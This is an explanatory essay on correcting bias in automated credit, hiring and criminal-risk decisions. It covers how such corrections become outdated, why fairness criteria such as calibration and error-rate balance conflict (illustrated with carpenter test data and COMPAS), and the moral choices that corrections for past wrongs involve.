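# Correcting bias in automated decisions when standards of fairness change with time and context

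## What a bias correction is and how it can become outdated

A bias correction is a deliberate change to the data, formula, score or threshold behind an automated decision, made to remove an error or an unfairness between groups. Lenders, employers, courts and welfare agencies use formulas to predict how people will behave, and some of them adjust those formulas for fairness. The debate about how to do so is older than machine learning. Psychometricians were studying the fairness of educational tests in the 1960s, as Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) note in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*.

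A correction can also go out of date. An institution adopts it for reasons that hold at the time, but the applicants, the research or the law may change over the years while the correction stays in place. Lending is a simple example.

### One loan application

A woman applies for a loan. The lender obtains her credit file, which lists her accounts, balances, missed payments and any bankruptcies, and a formula turns the file into a single number, the score. Analysts fitted that formula to the files of past borrowers, each paired with an outcome label, a yes-or-no record of what they wanted to predict. VantageScore 4.0, a common American credit score, predicts whether a person will fall 90 or more days behind on a debt, so its label records whether each past borrower did.

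Suppose the forecast gives the woman a score of 650. The lender approves applications that score above a threshold, which it sets according to how much risk it will accept. She would get the loan with a threshold of 640 but not with one of 660, even though she and the forecast are the same in both cases.

Human choices affect automated decisions well before anyone sets the threshold. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. They found that young adults' long delinquencies come most often from unpaid phone, television and utility bills, then from medical bills, and much less often from loans or credit cards. A lender that wants to predict loan repayment is therefore using a label that mostly reflects other debts. The records also have gaps. As Mitchell and colleagues explain,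 a lender learns who repays only among the people to whom it lent, and can only guess about those it refused. Some gaps are intentional. American credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on its type, and this rule reflects a judgment about how long a past failure should count against someone much more than a concern for accuracy.

A protected group is a set of people who share a trait on which the law forbids lenders to discriminate. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, lists race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age among the traits protected in the United States. Scoring formulas cannot use race as an input, but Bakker and colleagues report that the average VantageScore in 2020 was 719 for White, 670 for Hispanic and 621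 for Black individuals. These averages reflect different base rates, where a base rate is the share of a group that has the predicted outcome. By age 30, 73% of Black individuals had a delinquency of 90 days or more on their credit report, compared with 36% of White individuals.

### Statistical bias and historical unfairness

Someone who calls such a score biased may mean that it predicts inaccurately, or that it predicts accurately but relies on circumstances that past injustice created. The two complaints require different remedies.

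Statistical bias is a systematic gap between what a score predicts and what happens. Bakker and colleagues followed people aged 35 to 42 with a score of exactly 650 for four years. In that time, 61% of the Black individuals, 47% of the White individuals and 39% of the Asian individuals became delinquent, so the score understated the differences in risk between the groups. Comparing people with the same repayment outcome shows a bias in the other direction. The Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, an account of the same research, describes 25-year-olds with perfect repayment records both before and after the scoring date. Among them, Black consumers had scores more than 30 points lower on average than White consumers. The score therefore underestimates the risk of Black borrowers as a group, even though it overestimates the risk of those who always pay.

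A score can mispredict even when there was no past injustice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of a bank whose training data happen to include several borrowers named Jamila, all of whom defaulted. A formula fitted to those data could give every later Jamila a lower score because of that coincidence. Other errors come from treating a record as evidence of something it does not measure. The Gradient's *What does it really mean for an algorithm to be biased?* argues that a measurement can be biased only in relation to what it is claimed to measure. A bank's file may record bank loans perfectly but still be a poor measure of reliability, for instance for immigrants who repaid informal lenders.

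Historical unfairness means past wrongs that still shape the traits, records or outcomes used to build a score. According to *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019), it can be present even when the data are perfectly measured and sampled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a bank whose formula does not have access to race but gives Black applicants lower scores on average because they have less wealth and income. If earlier discrimination caused that difference, the bank may compound the injustice by acting on a correct prediction. The philosopher Deborah Hellman considers this a moral reason not to act on the prediction, though other reasons can outweigh it. More accurate data would not remove this reason, because it applies even when the prediction is correct.

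A gap between groups is not enough to establish historical unfairness. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines historical bias as a dependence between a relevant variable and a sensitive trait that "in principle" should not exist, so anyone who applies the label has already judged that the gap should not exist. Claims about what caused the gap also need evidence. In the delinquency data of Bakker and colleagues, income and wealth account for at most 10 to 35% of the gaps between groups, so a correction for wealth alone would leave most of the difference. Much of the rest may stem from childhood surroundings, which may themselves reflect past injustice, but Bakker and colleagues call their evidence on this point suggestive.

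### Where a correction enters

Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, surveyed 341 publications on methods of correction. Of these, 123 changed the training data, 212 changed the fitting and 56 changed a formula or its results after fitting, with some publications doing more than one. Among the late changes it helps to keep the score apart from the threshold, which gives four places in all:

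1. Training data: before fitting, analysts give extra weight to past borrowers who repaid and who come from a group with few recorded repayments.
2. Fitting of the formula: analysts add a penalty that grows as the predictions for two groups move apart, so that the fitting gives up some accuracy to keep them close.
3. The score itself: the lender adds points to the scores of a group whose repayment the formula underestimates.
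4. The threshold: the lender leaves every score alone but approves one group above 640 and another above 660.

An applicant who saw the lender's rules could spot a separate threshold fairly easily. A reweighted training set would be much harder to detect, because its effect is spread through the whole formula. How well a correction works also depends on the data. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) shows that fairness constraints can make unfairness worse when analysts impose them naively on flawed data, and that different fairness criteria withstand different flaws. For example, if a lender's files are missing many repayments by one group, a correction that uses those files to count the group's reliable borrowers will undercount them.

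### Equal treatment, equal outcome and their legal counterparts

Most corrections aim at some idea of a fair result, and two ideas are common. Equal treatment means that the lender applies the same scoring rule and threshold to every group. Equal outcome means that the lender approves each group at the same rate.

In *The Long Arc of Fairness*, Schwöbel and Remmers (2022) discuss a common version of equal treatment called "blindness", in which the decision-maker leaves out the protected trait. They object that other variables carry the same information. A lender that scored people partly by ZIP code would apply one rule to everyone and still reject a disproportionate number of Black applicants, because housing segregation has tied ZIP code to race. A standard of equal outcomes would catch this because it considers only who gets the loan. But when a smaller share of one group would repay,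 equal approval rates require the lender to choose some weaker applicants over stronger ones.

American law has a rough counterpart to each idea. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, as when a lender sets separate thresholds for men and women. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The match is loosest for disparate impact, because a lender can defend a rule with unequal results by showing a legitimate reason for it, whereas equal outcome as a standard allows no such defence.

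### Four ways a correction becomes outdated

A correction can become outdated when the population changes. Suppose a lender adds points to immigrants' scores because many of them repaid informal loans that no credit bureau recorded. Once most new immigrant applicants borrow from banks, the formula already counts their repayments, and the extra points count them again. Such changes are called drift, which includes changes in the people and in how their traits relate to repayment. Sometimes the decisions cause the drift. Mitchell and colleagues cite work by Bernard Harcourt showing that prediction-based decisions can backfire if people change their behaviour in response.

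In other cases, the borrowers don't change, but the factual premise turns out to be wrong. In 2022 the company behind VantageScore reported that its score showed no racial bias in predicting delinquency, but it had inferred race from ZIP codes. Bakker and colleagues got the same result when they used ZIP codes, but found a clear gap when they used individual records of race. Federal Reserve research on data from 2003 and 2004 had also found a gap, so the published answer has changed twice. The mistaken premise here supported leaving a score alone, but a similar mistake could just as easily support an unnecessary correction.

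Values or laws can change while the facts stay the same. In April 2026 the CFPB removed the "effects test", its term for disparate impact, from its lending rule, saying that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise such claims. A lender that had adjusted its formula only to avoid those claims under that act lost its legal reason for the adjustment, although applicants were no more or less likely to repay. The change may not last. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a law firm's note on the rule, gives July 21, 2026 as the effective date and says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the regulator.

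Finally, a correction can become outdated because the wrong it addresses has been put right, or because an authority decides that it has. The same rule barred for-profit lenders from reserving special credit programmes for people of a particular race, colour, national origin or sex. Such programmes had served groups who would otherwise probably get no credit or get it on worse terms. The CFPB found that fifty years of anti-discrimination law had reshaped credit markets, and that it had no evidence of any market where people would effectively be denied credit because of those traits without the programmes. Opponents replied that the need persists, and one put the net worth of typical White families at about $300,000 and that of Black families at $45,000. The regulator looked at whether lenders still shut people out because of race. Its critics looked at whether the damage from earlier exclusion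 remained, which it can even after lenders stop excluding people.

A correction can become outdated in more than one of these ways at once. The CFPB argued against the programmes partly by citing recent Supreme Court decisions on equal protection, and partly by claiming that markets had changed and the original problem had been repaired.

### Dependence on time and dependence on context

A correction depends on time if it suits a use at one date but not at another, and on context if it suits one use but not another at the same date. The four ways a correction can become outdated all concern time. A correction can suit one use and not another even if nobody has learned anything or changed their mind.

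The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a score for the risk of reoffending. Suppose the score wrongly marks more Black than White inmates as high-risk. That seems unfair to the Black inmates if a high score keeps them in prison, but not if it gives them access to helpful services. The Gradient gives an example involving software that represents words as numbers based on how people have used them. An employer who screens résumés with this software has good reason to remove the association between men and careers, while a scholar who studies the place of women in old novels needs to keep it.

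A change of context can be mistaken for a change over time. Bakker and colleagues found the gap in delinquency at equal scores among people with credit files generally, but they note that Blattner and Nelson (2024) found no such gap among mortgage applicants. A lender that applied a correction from the general population to mortgage applicants might see it fail and suspect drift, when the lender was only scoring a different group and the borrowers had not changed. To tell the two apart, the lender would have to compare current mortgage applicants with earlier ones.

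## Why equal treatment and equal outcome conflict

A lender or employer has to check its decisions against a standard of fairness to find out whether a correction still works. The common standards can lead to opposite conclusions about the same people, even without drift or a change of use. This conflict arises from arithmetic, as a table of 136 carpenters can show.

### Five standards and their formulas

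Suppose an employer selects everyone whose score S is above a threshold t. Let G be a person's group, a or b. Let Y = 1 if the person has the outcome the score is meant to predict, such as doing the job well, and Y = 0 otherwise. P(A | B) is the share of people with property B who also have property A.

- Equal treatment: the formula for S and the threshold t are the same for everyone, and G enters neither.
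- Equal outcome: P(S > t | G = a) = P(S > t | G = b).
- Predictive parity: P(Y = 1 | S > t, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S > t, G = b).
- Calibration: P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b) = s, for every score s, where the score is a stated probability.
- Error-rate balance: P(S > t | Y = 0, G = a) = P(S > t | Y = 0, G = b), and P(S ≤ t | Y = 1, G = a) = P(S ≤ t | Y = 1, G = b).

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives the four statistical definitions in this form, except that its version of calibration omits the final "= s". That version requires only that a given score correspond to the same success rate in both groups, even if that rate is not s.

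Here p is the base rate. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of selected people who succeed. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good workers who pass, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of good workers who fail, so FNR = 1 − TPR. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of poor workers who pass.

Anyone who can read an employer's rules can check for equal treatment. Error-rate balance is much harder to check because it also depends on the people the employer rejected.

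### The carpenters

The National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* avoids this difficulty by using a study of 91 White and 45 Black carpenters who already had jobs. It is a chapter of a 1989 report on a test that American public employment offices gave to job seekers. The carpenters took this test, and their supervisors rated all of them, including those the test would have screened out. The report then divided them into passes and fails and into good and poor workers, using cut-offs that it calls arbitrary.

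| | White, passed | White, failed | Black, passed | Black, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good workers | 60 | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Poor workers | 9 | 11 | 5 | 24 |

The test used the same passing mark for both groups, so it meets the standard of equal treatment, but it fails equal outcome, predictive parity and error-rate balance. Calibration cannot be computed because the table shows only passes and fails, not scores.

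| Measure | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (p) | 71/91 = 78% | 16/45 = 36% |
| Selection rate | 69/91 = 76% | 13/45 = 29% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 60/69 = 87% | 8/13 = 62% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 9/20 = 45% | 5/29 = 17% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | 11/71 = 15% | 8/16 = 50% |

Suppose an employer compares carpenters who got the same test result. Among those who passed, 38% of Black carpenters and 13% of White carpenters turned out to be poor workers. Among those who failed, a quarter of Black carpenters and half of White carpenters were good at the job. By this comparison, the test favors Black carpenters, and the National Academies call it predictively unfair to Whites.

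The employer could instead compare carpenters whose work is equally good. Half of the good Black carpenters failed the test, against 15% of the good White ones, while weak White carpenters passed far more often than weak Black ones. By this measure, the test is biased against Black workers. The data are the same, but the rates are now calculated among people with the same job performance rather than among people with the same test result.

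People easily confuse the two calculations. Richard Seymour, who spoke to the report's committee for the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, had data on 47 jobs in which good Black workers failed the test disproportionately often. He concluded that tests underpredict how well Black people will do at work. The National Academies replied that he was mistaken, because the test tended, if anything, to overpredict their performance slightly, and that good Black workers failed more often for another reason. An imperfect test gives low scores to some good workers in every group. A group with a lower average score has a larger share of its good workers below the passing mark, even if the test gives the same score to any two people with the same ability and the same luck.

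The carpenter sample is too small to support many conclusions about American workplaces. The table includes only 16 good Black carpenters, so one more pass or fail would move their pass rate by six percentage points. The comparison also relies on the supervisors' ratings being accurate. But the conflict between the two readings does not depend on the sample, as a little algebra shows.

### Why the rates cannot all match

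In a group of N people there are pN good workers and (1 − p)N poor ones. The number of good workers who pass is TPR × pN, and the number of poor workers who pass is FPR × (1 − p)N. Since PPV is the share of good workers among those who pass, the ratio of poor to good among them is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Therefore

[FPR × (1 − p)] / [TPR × p] = (1 − PPV) / PPV,

and rearranging gives

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR.

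The carpenters satisfy this identity, as any group must:

- White: (71/20) × (9/60) × (60/71) = 9/20 = 45%.
- Black: (16/29) × (5/8) × (8/16) = 5/29 = 17%.

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR, the last two factors are the same for both, so their false positive rates can match only if p/(1 − p) also matches, which requires equal base rates. The exception is when the last two factors multiply to zero, either because PPV = 1 and no poor worker passes, or because TPR = 0 and no good worker does. A perfect test has PPV = 1. So does an extremely strict test that passes only a few people who are certain to succeed, but the people it turns away would then succeed at different rates in the two groups. Except in these perfect or degenerate cases, groups with unequal base rates cannot have both predictive parity and error-rate balance.

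If the test had had the same error rates for Black carpenters as it had for White ones, 51% of the Black carpenters who passed would have been good workers, compared with 87% of the White carpenters who passed. To raise the Black figure to 87% while still passing good Black workers as often as good White ones, the test would have had to pass only 7% of the Black carpenters who were poor workers, although it passed 45% of the White carpenters who were poor workers.

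Equal outcome conflicts with error-rate balance for a similar reason. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, the difference between their selection rates is the difference in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). This is zero only if the base rates are equal or if good and poor workers are equally likely to pass. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) derives its condition the same way, by fixing both error rates and setting the selection rates equal. If the error rates for Black carpenters had matched those for White carpenters, 59% of the Black carpenters would have passed, still well short of 76%.

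Achieving both equal outcome and predictive parity at a single threshold is possible but can be hard. Passing 76% of the Black carpenters means passing 34 people, of whom at most 16 can be good workers, so PPV could not exceed 47%. An employer could meet both standards by selecting far fewer people from both groups. But a good White carpenter would then be less than half as likely to be selected as a good Black carpenter, because the proportion of good workers is more than twice as high among White carpenters, while the same share of each group is selected.

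### What an adjustment gains and loses

The psychologist Linda Gottfredson, a critic of such corrections, simulated one for the carpenters' scores in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (1994). Her simulation raises every Black carpenter's score by about one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) and leaves White scores unchanged. The increase is enough for good Black workers to fail about as rarely as good White ones. Among the good Black workers, 14 now pass and 2 fail. Among the poor ones, 17 pass and 12 fail.

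The adjustment helps good Black carpenters, whose false negative rate falls from 50% to 13%, close to the White rate of 15%. It also brings the groups close to equal outcome, as the Black selection rate rises from 29% to 69%. For Black carpenters, however, the false positive rate rises from 17% to 59%, PPV falls from 62% to 45%, and the share classified correctly falls from 71% to 58%. The adjustment also ends equal treatment, since a White carpenter now needs a higher raw score than a Black carpenter to pass. The identity still holds with the new numbers: (16/29) × (17/14) × (14/16) = 17/29 = 59%.

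Eighteen more Black carpenters pass than before, six of them good workers and twelve poor. Gottfredson stresses that this makes two new mistakes for every old one corrected. She adds that, among the people hired, being Black would become strongly associated with being a poor worker. A good Black carpenter would be more likely to stress that their chance of passing had risen from one in two to seven in eight. Both descriptions are correct, and neither gives a reason to count one kind of error as worse than the other.

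The adjustment does not achieve error-rate balance either. It matches the false negative rates, but the false positive rate, which used to be lower for Black carpenters, is now higher for them. Moving one group's threshold changes both of its error rates, so matching one rate across groups usually leaves the other unequal. More elaborate methods can match both. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, credit Moritz Hardt and colleagues with procedures that can do so because they are not designed to achieve calibration.

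### The dispute over COMPAS

The conflict became widely known in May 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial formula that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. American judges consult it when they decide on bail and sentences. Here, Y = 1 means that the police arrest the person again, and "selection" means a high-risk label. The harmful mistake is therefore the false positive, a high-risk label for someone who would not have reoffended, rather than the false negative, as it was for the carpenters.

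ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and tracked the defendants for two years. It reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as White ones to have had a high-risk label. Chouldechova analysed the same records for 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants, counting scores above 4 as high-risk. Her results imply false positive rates of about 45% for Black defendants and 23% for White defendants. Differences in criminal history explain part of this gap. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones, and still 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

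Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. Defendants labeled high-risk reoffended at about the same rate in both groups (59% for White defendants), so the formula had predictive parity. Other researchers found that it was calibrated in Chouldechova's sense. Some critics thought a cut-off of 4 was too low and preferred 7, but the error rates were unequal at 7 too. Raghavan's survey *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* points out that the two sides agreed about the data but disagreed about how to measure bias.

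COMPAS could not have met both criteria. The base rates of reoffending were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. Chouldechova used the identity to prove that when base rates differ, a score with predictive parity at some threshold cannot also have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates at that threshold, unless it predicts perfectly. COMPAS was far from perfect, since by Northpointe's own analysis it would rank a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender only about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

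She also calculated that if PPV stayed at 59% for both groups and the Black false positive rate fell to the White level, the Black false negative rate would have to rise to around 70%. Most Black defendants who went on to reoffend would then have had a low-risk label. She thought it was better, at least in some cases, to give up predictive parity, for instance by setting separate thresholds for the two groups.

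To show why error rates matter to defendants, Chouldechova considered a sentencing rule under which a high-risk label adds a fixed amount to the sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups is that amount multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the label added a year, the Broward County rates would mean that the average Black non-reoffender served about eleven weeks more than the average white one. Chouldechova acknowledges that the data record arrests rather than offences, so the measured error rates for both groups will be wrong if the police catch offenders from one group more often than those from the other.

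### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's proof concerns a yes-or-no label. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for scores that state a probability, under three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of v, a share v have the predicted outcome.
- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
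- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions adapt error-rate balance to scores by using average scores instead of a threshold. Under the theorem, all three conditions can hold together only if base rates are equal across groups or prediction is perfect, meaning that the available data determine each person's outcome with certainty.

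The proof is short. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. By the balance conditions, x and y are the same in both groups. By calibration, the scores in a group add up to the number of people with the outcome, so the average score equals the base rate:

(1 − p)x + py = p, or x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y).

Each group has one such line. With the carpenters' base rates, the lines are x = 3.55(1 − y) and x = 0.55(1 − y), and they meet only at x = 0, y = 1. At that point, everyone with the outcome has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0, which is perfect prediction.

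The theorem allows the data to include group membership, so taking race into account in a formula does not avoid the conflict. The result also applies to human judges, as Raghavan notes in a survey, because it covers anyone who predicts risk by any method. When base rates are equal, the three conditions can all be met, but this is not guaranteed. Kleinberg and colleagues show that it is possible by giving everyone the same score, which satisfies all three conditions but does not help tell people apart.

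Equal outcome also conflicts with other standards of fairness. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) compares three requirements for a score: that it have the same distribution in both groups, that it have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome, and that it be calibrated. When base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can meet any two of them. A score that meets the first two carries no information about the outcome. A calibrated score cannot have the same distribution in both groups, because calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate.

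Before 2016, early researchers on test fairness had already found that their definitions conflicted, as Matsui Smola and Smola note. The National Academies had also written, in the chapter with the carpenters, that a test could be fair in both of their senses only if it predicted perfectly or if scores and performance had the same joint distribution in every group.

### How close the standards can come

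Few institutions would insist on exact equality, but Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem. As the permitted departures from the three conditions shrink towards zero, the data must approach either perfect prediction or equal base rates. The result leaves open how far the data can be from both cases at the tolerances people would accept in practice.

Many models may come close to equality on several fairness measures at once. In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues allowed small gaps between groups in false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive value. They found many models that kept all three gaps within the limits when base rates differed moderately, and confirmed this on five real datasets. Staying within the limits was often easier when the institution had few places to fill.

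Tolerating small differences between groups helps more when their base rates are close. Suppose two groups have base rates of 50% and 40%, about the same gap that Bell and colleagues cite between the high-school graduation rates of White students and Black and Brown students in the United States. If TPR is 70% in both groups, and FPR is 30% in the first and 25% in the second, the identity gives PPVs of 70% and 65%, so no measure differs by more than five points. Tolerance helps much less with the carpenters, whose base rates are 42 points apart. Even if FPR were ten points lower for Black carpenters than for White carpenters, and TPR ten points higher, only 60% of the Black carpenters who passed would be good workers, compared with 87% of the White carpenters who passed.

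Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, adjust a model's results after fitting to come as close as possible to equal outcome, error-rate balance and predictive parity all at once, and report little loss of performance. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) derives decisions with predictive parity from scores that are calibrated in each group. Calibrated scores alone do not guarantee predictive parity. If one group's selected members have scores just above the threshold and the other's have scores far above it, the two groups will succeed at different rates. When the scores are slightly miscalibrated, the gap in PPV is at most twice the largest calibration error, so an error of three points could produce a gap of up to six.

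These results weaken the claim that fairness is impossible, at least where base rates are fairly close, but the remaining gaps still matter. Among 10,000 people who would never reoffend, a false positive rate five percentage points higher means 500 more people are wrongly labeled.

### Hedden's coins

The theorems are troubling only if fairness requires the standards that conflict. The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that it does not require most of them. Fleisher describes Hedden's central example in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*. Each person receives a coin at random and goes at random into room A or room B. Each coin is labelled with its true chance of landing heads. The predictor uses that number as the score and predicts heads whenever it is above 0.5. These predictions seem clearly fair to everyone.

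Suppose room A has 12 people with coins marked 0.75 and 8 with coins marked 0.125, while room B has 10 people with coins marked 0.6 and 10 with coins marked 0.4. We expect 10 heads among the 20 people in each room, so the base rates are equal. The predictor predicts heads for the people with the 0.75 and 0.6 coins, who make up 60% of room A and 50% of room B. We expect those predictions to be right 75% of the time in room A and 60% in room B. The expected false positive rates are 3 in 10 and 4 in 10, and the expected false negative rates are 1 in 10 and 4 in 10. Equal outcome, predictive parity and error-rate balance therefore all fail, and only calibration holds.

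The rates differ because the coins in room A are more lopsided and so easier to predict. Raghavan's survey describes a related point that Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel make about real decisions. A group's false positive rate depends partly on people whose risk is far from the threshold, so it can change when more high-risk people enter the group, even if the decision rule and the results for everyone near the threshold stay the same.

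Hedden concluded that fairness requires only one of the usual statistical criteria, calibration. Without it, the same score has different "evidential import" for different groups, which he regards as treating people differently because of their group (Hedden, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Some critics deny that we can learn anything about real predictions from the coins. Eleonora Viganò and colleagues object that each label gives the coin's own chance of heads, whereas a credit or risk score infers something about one person from other people's records. Fleisher thinks the example is easy to repair by supposing that the coins come from factory batches and the labels show how earlier coins from the same batch landed. The predictor then judges each coin by the results of similar coins, and still seems fair.

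Another reply is that nobody has suffered for belonging to room B. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argue that when a model works less well for a disadvantaged group because of past injustice, that history can give people a reason to care about the difference. This reply is compatible with most of what Hedden claimed. One case where unequal error rates are harmless would be enough to refute the claim that fairness always requires equal rates, but it would leave open whether unequal error rates between Black and White defendants in Florida are unfair.

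Fairness does not always require calibration. Fleisher imagines a city that must decide which houses to clear of lead paint. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead in their homes, removing it is cheap, and a missed house could poison a child. The city therefore gives every house the maximum score of 10 and clears them all. Houses with the same score now have different rates of lead depending on whether the owner is Black or White, so calibration fails, but no owner has grounds for complaint. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lily Hu argues more generally that it is misleading to say a calibrated score means the same thing whatever group a person is in, because everyone belongs to many groups and no imperfect score can be calibrated for all of them.

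A calibrated score can still be unfair. Benjamin Eva describes a bank that scores mortgage applicants only by ZIP code in order to turn away Black applicants. If Black and White residents of the same ZIP code default at similar rates, the score is calibrated even though the bank is deliberately discriminating.

### Fairness criteria as evidence

Fleisher concludes from cases like these that no statistical criterion is either necessary or sufficient for fairness. He proposes treating the criteria as evidence. A fingerprint on a murder weapon is evidence against a suspect, even though murderers can wear gloves and innocent people can be framed. Similarly, unequal false positive rates can be evidence that a system is unfair, and later information can weaken or outweigh that evidence.

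An auditor would first ask what results a fair system would produce, given what is known about the people and the purpose, and then compare the actual results with those. Fleisher gives the example of a credit score that helps consumers judge whether they could repay a loan. The score should be equally informative for everyone, so poor calibration would suggest unfairness. If the groups are known to repay at different rates, unequal false positive rates are mathematically expected and would not suggest unfairness. He judges COMPAS differently. Its calibration counts in its favour, but he gives more weight to the evidence from its false positives because they affect who is jailed unnecessarily.

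The account also explains why a correction can improve a statistic without helping anyone. A court could equalise false positive rates by raising White defendants' scores until enough of them were wrongly marked as high-risk, but Black defendants would be no better off. Fleisher compares this to sticking one's head in the sand, which changes the evidence of danger without reducing the danger.

A longer list of criteria would not solve the problem. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if the two groups' data differ at all, a model can pass every test on a finite list and still fail another, even when base rates are equal. Each test compares one average between the groups, and two different populations can match on any finite number of averages. However, this result treats every difference between the groups' data as possible unfairness. Someone who thinks some differences are fair has less reason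 to worry that a model could fail a further test.

Fleisher's approach removes the contradiction between the criteria, since evidence can support opposing conclusions. It does less to settle disputes. Two auditors who disagree about what a fair employment test would produce could both apply his method correctly to the carpenters and reach opposite conclusions.

### Changing the decision instead of the metric

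Green (2022) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that searching for the right metric is a mistake. A perfectly accurate risk score would satisfy both calibration and error-rate balance. But if Black defendants reoffend at higher rates, because of conditions that past and present discrimination created, courts that jailed everyone with a high score would still jail a larger share of Black defendants. Green considers that outcome unjust even though the score meets both criteria.

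Green points to two things that make the conflict matter: the groups have different base rates, and the decision punishes people for the trait in question. Reformers can work on either. He suggests narrowing the difference in base rates by widening access to education, welfare and affordable housing, all of which reduce crime, and by repealing laws that criminalised behaviour in order to subjugate minorities. Courts could lower the stakes by detaining fewer people and responding to high risk with practical support. He reports that several jurisdictions stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. He still accepts the usual metrics where the differences between groups do not reflect a social hierarchy and the decision does not worsen one.

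The same approach could apply to college admissions. The choice between a uniform standard and affirmative action would matter less if schools were more equal, or if people without degrees had better prospects. Even Gottfredson, who opposed adjusting scores, wanted more effort put into training that would raise skills.

Green calls this an escape from the impossibility of fairness, but that describes some of his proposals better than others. Closing the gap in base rates would remove the condition the theorems depend on, while lowering the stakes would not. As Raghavan observes in his survey, a formula that picks out people who need support will still be miscalibrated or have unequal error rates, though the mistakes may be less objectionable. Raghavan also doubts that private companies have the expertise or the incentive to take on social reform, and Green accepts that his questions are difficult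 and politically contested. Green's remedies are also slow. An employer with 136 carpenters and 82 vacancies has to choose among the carpenters before anyone can equalise the schools, and the identity will apply to whatever method it uses.

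## Which value judgements a correction contains

An employer that has settled on a standard of fairness still has to decide how large a correction to make and who should get it. When the correction is for past wrongs, there is an argument that no amount of data can make these decisions for the employer:

1. A correction for past wrongs needs an estimate of how people would have scored without those wrongs.
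2. Data alone do not settle that estimate.
3. Someone therefore has to choose which disadvantages count, for which groups and how fully, and this is a moral choice.
4. So the correction contains contested values.

### Scores in a world without the wrongs

Suppose one group averages ten points less than another on a hiring test. This gap, m, is the sum of w, the part that exists because of past wrongs, and d, the part that would exist anyway. A full correction adds w points to each score in the lower-scoring group. The test results show only that m is 10, which fits w = 10 and d = 0 just as well as w = 3 and d = 7.

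Other evidence can narrow the range. In the credit data of Bakker and colleagues, income and wealth accounted for well under half of the gaps between groups. But a finding like this describes how scores vary with income today, whereas w depends on a history that did not happen. The employer would also have to choose among such histories, such as one in which it had never discriminated, one in which applicants' own schools had been equally good, and one in which there had been no slavery or segregation. Applicants might have scored differently in each. Statisticians could try to estimate these scores, but the employer could not determine from their data which history to use.

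People who check a test for bias can also miss distortions in it. *The Validity of Testing in Education and Employment* (U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, 1993) explains that experts check a test for statistical bias and also look for biased questions, by comparing how often people from different groups with the same total score answer each question correctly. This comparison misses anything that makes a group do worse throughout the test, because the group's total scores fall too. The Commission does not count every difference in average scores as test bias, since the cause may be something else, such as worse schooling, though that may be exactly the wrong that a correction is meant to offset.

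The choice of which disadvantages count is easiest to see in college admissions, the main example in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016). One admissions office might select students for their ability when they apply, and another for their potential at birth. A bad school reduces an applicant's ability at 18 but not their potential at birth, so only the second office needs to correct for bad schools. The paper connects this choice to the work of John Roemer, who holds that people should not lose out because of bad luck or the circumstances of their birth, but should answer for their own efforts and choices. People who agree with Roemer can still disagree about the age at which someone becomes responsible for their results. A legislature could decide this for the college, but it would be making the same moral choice.

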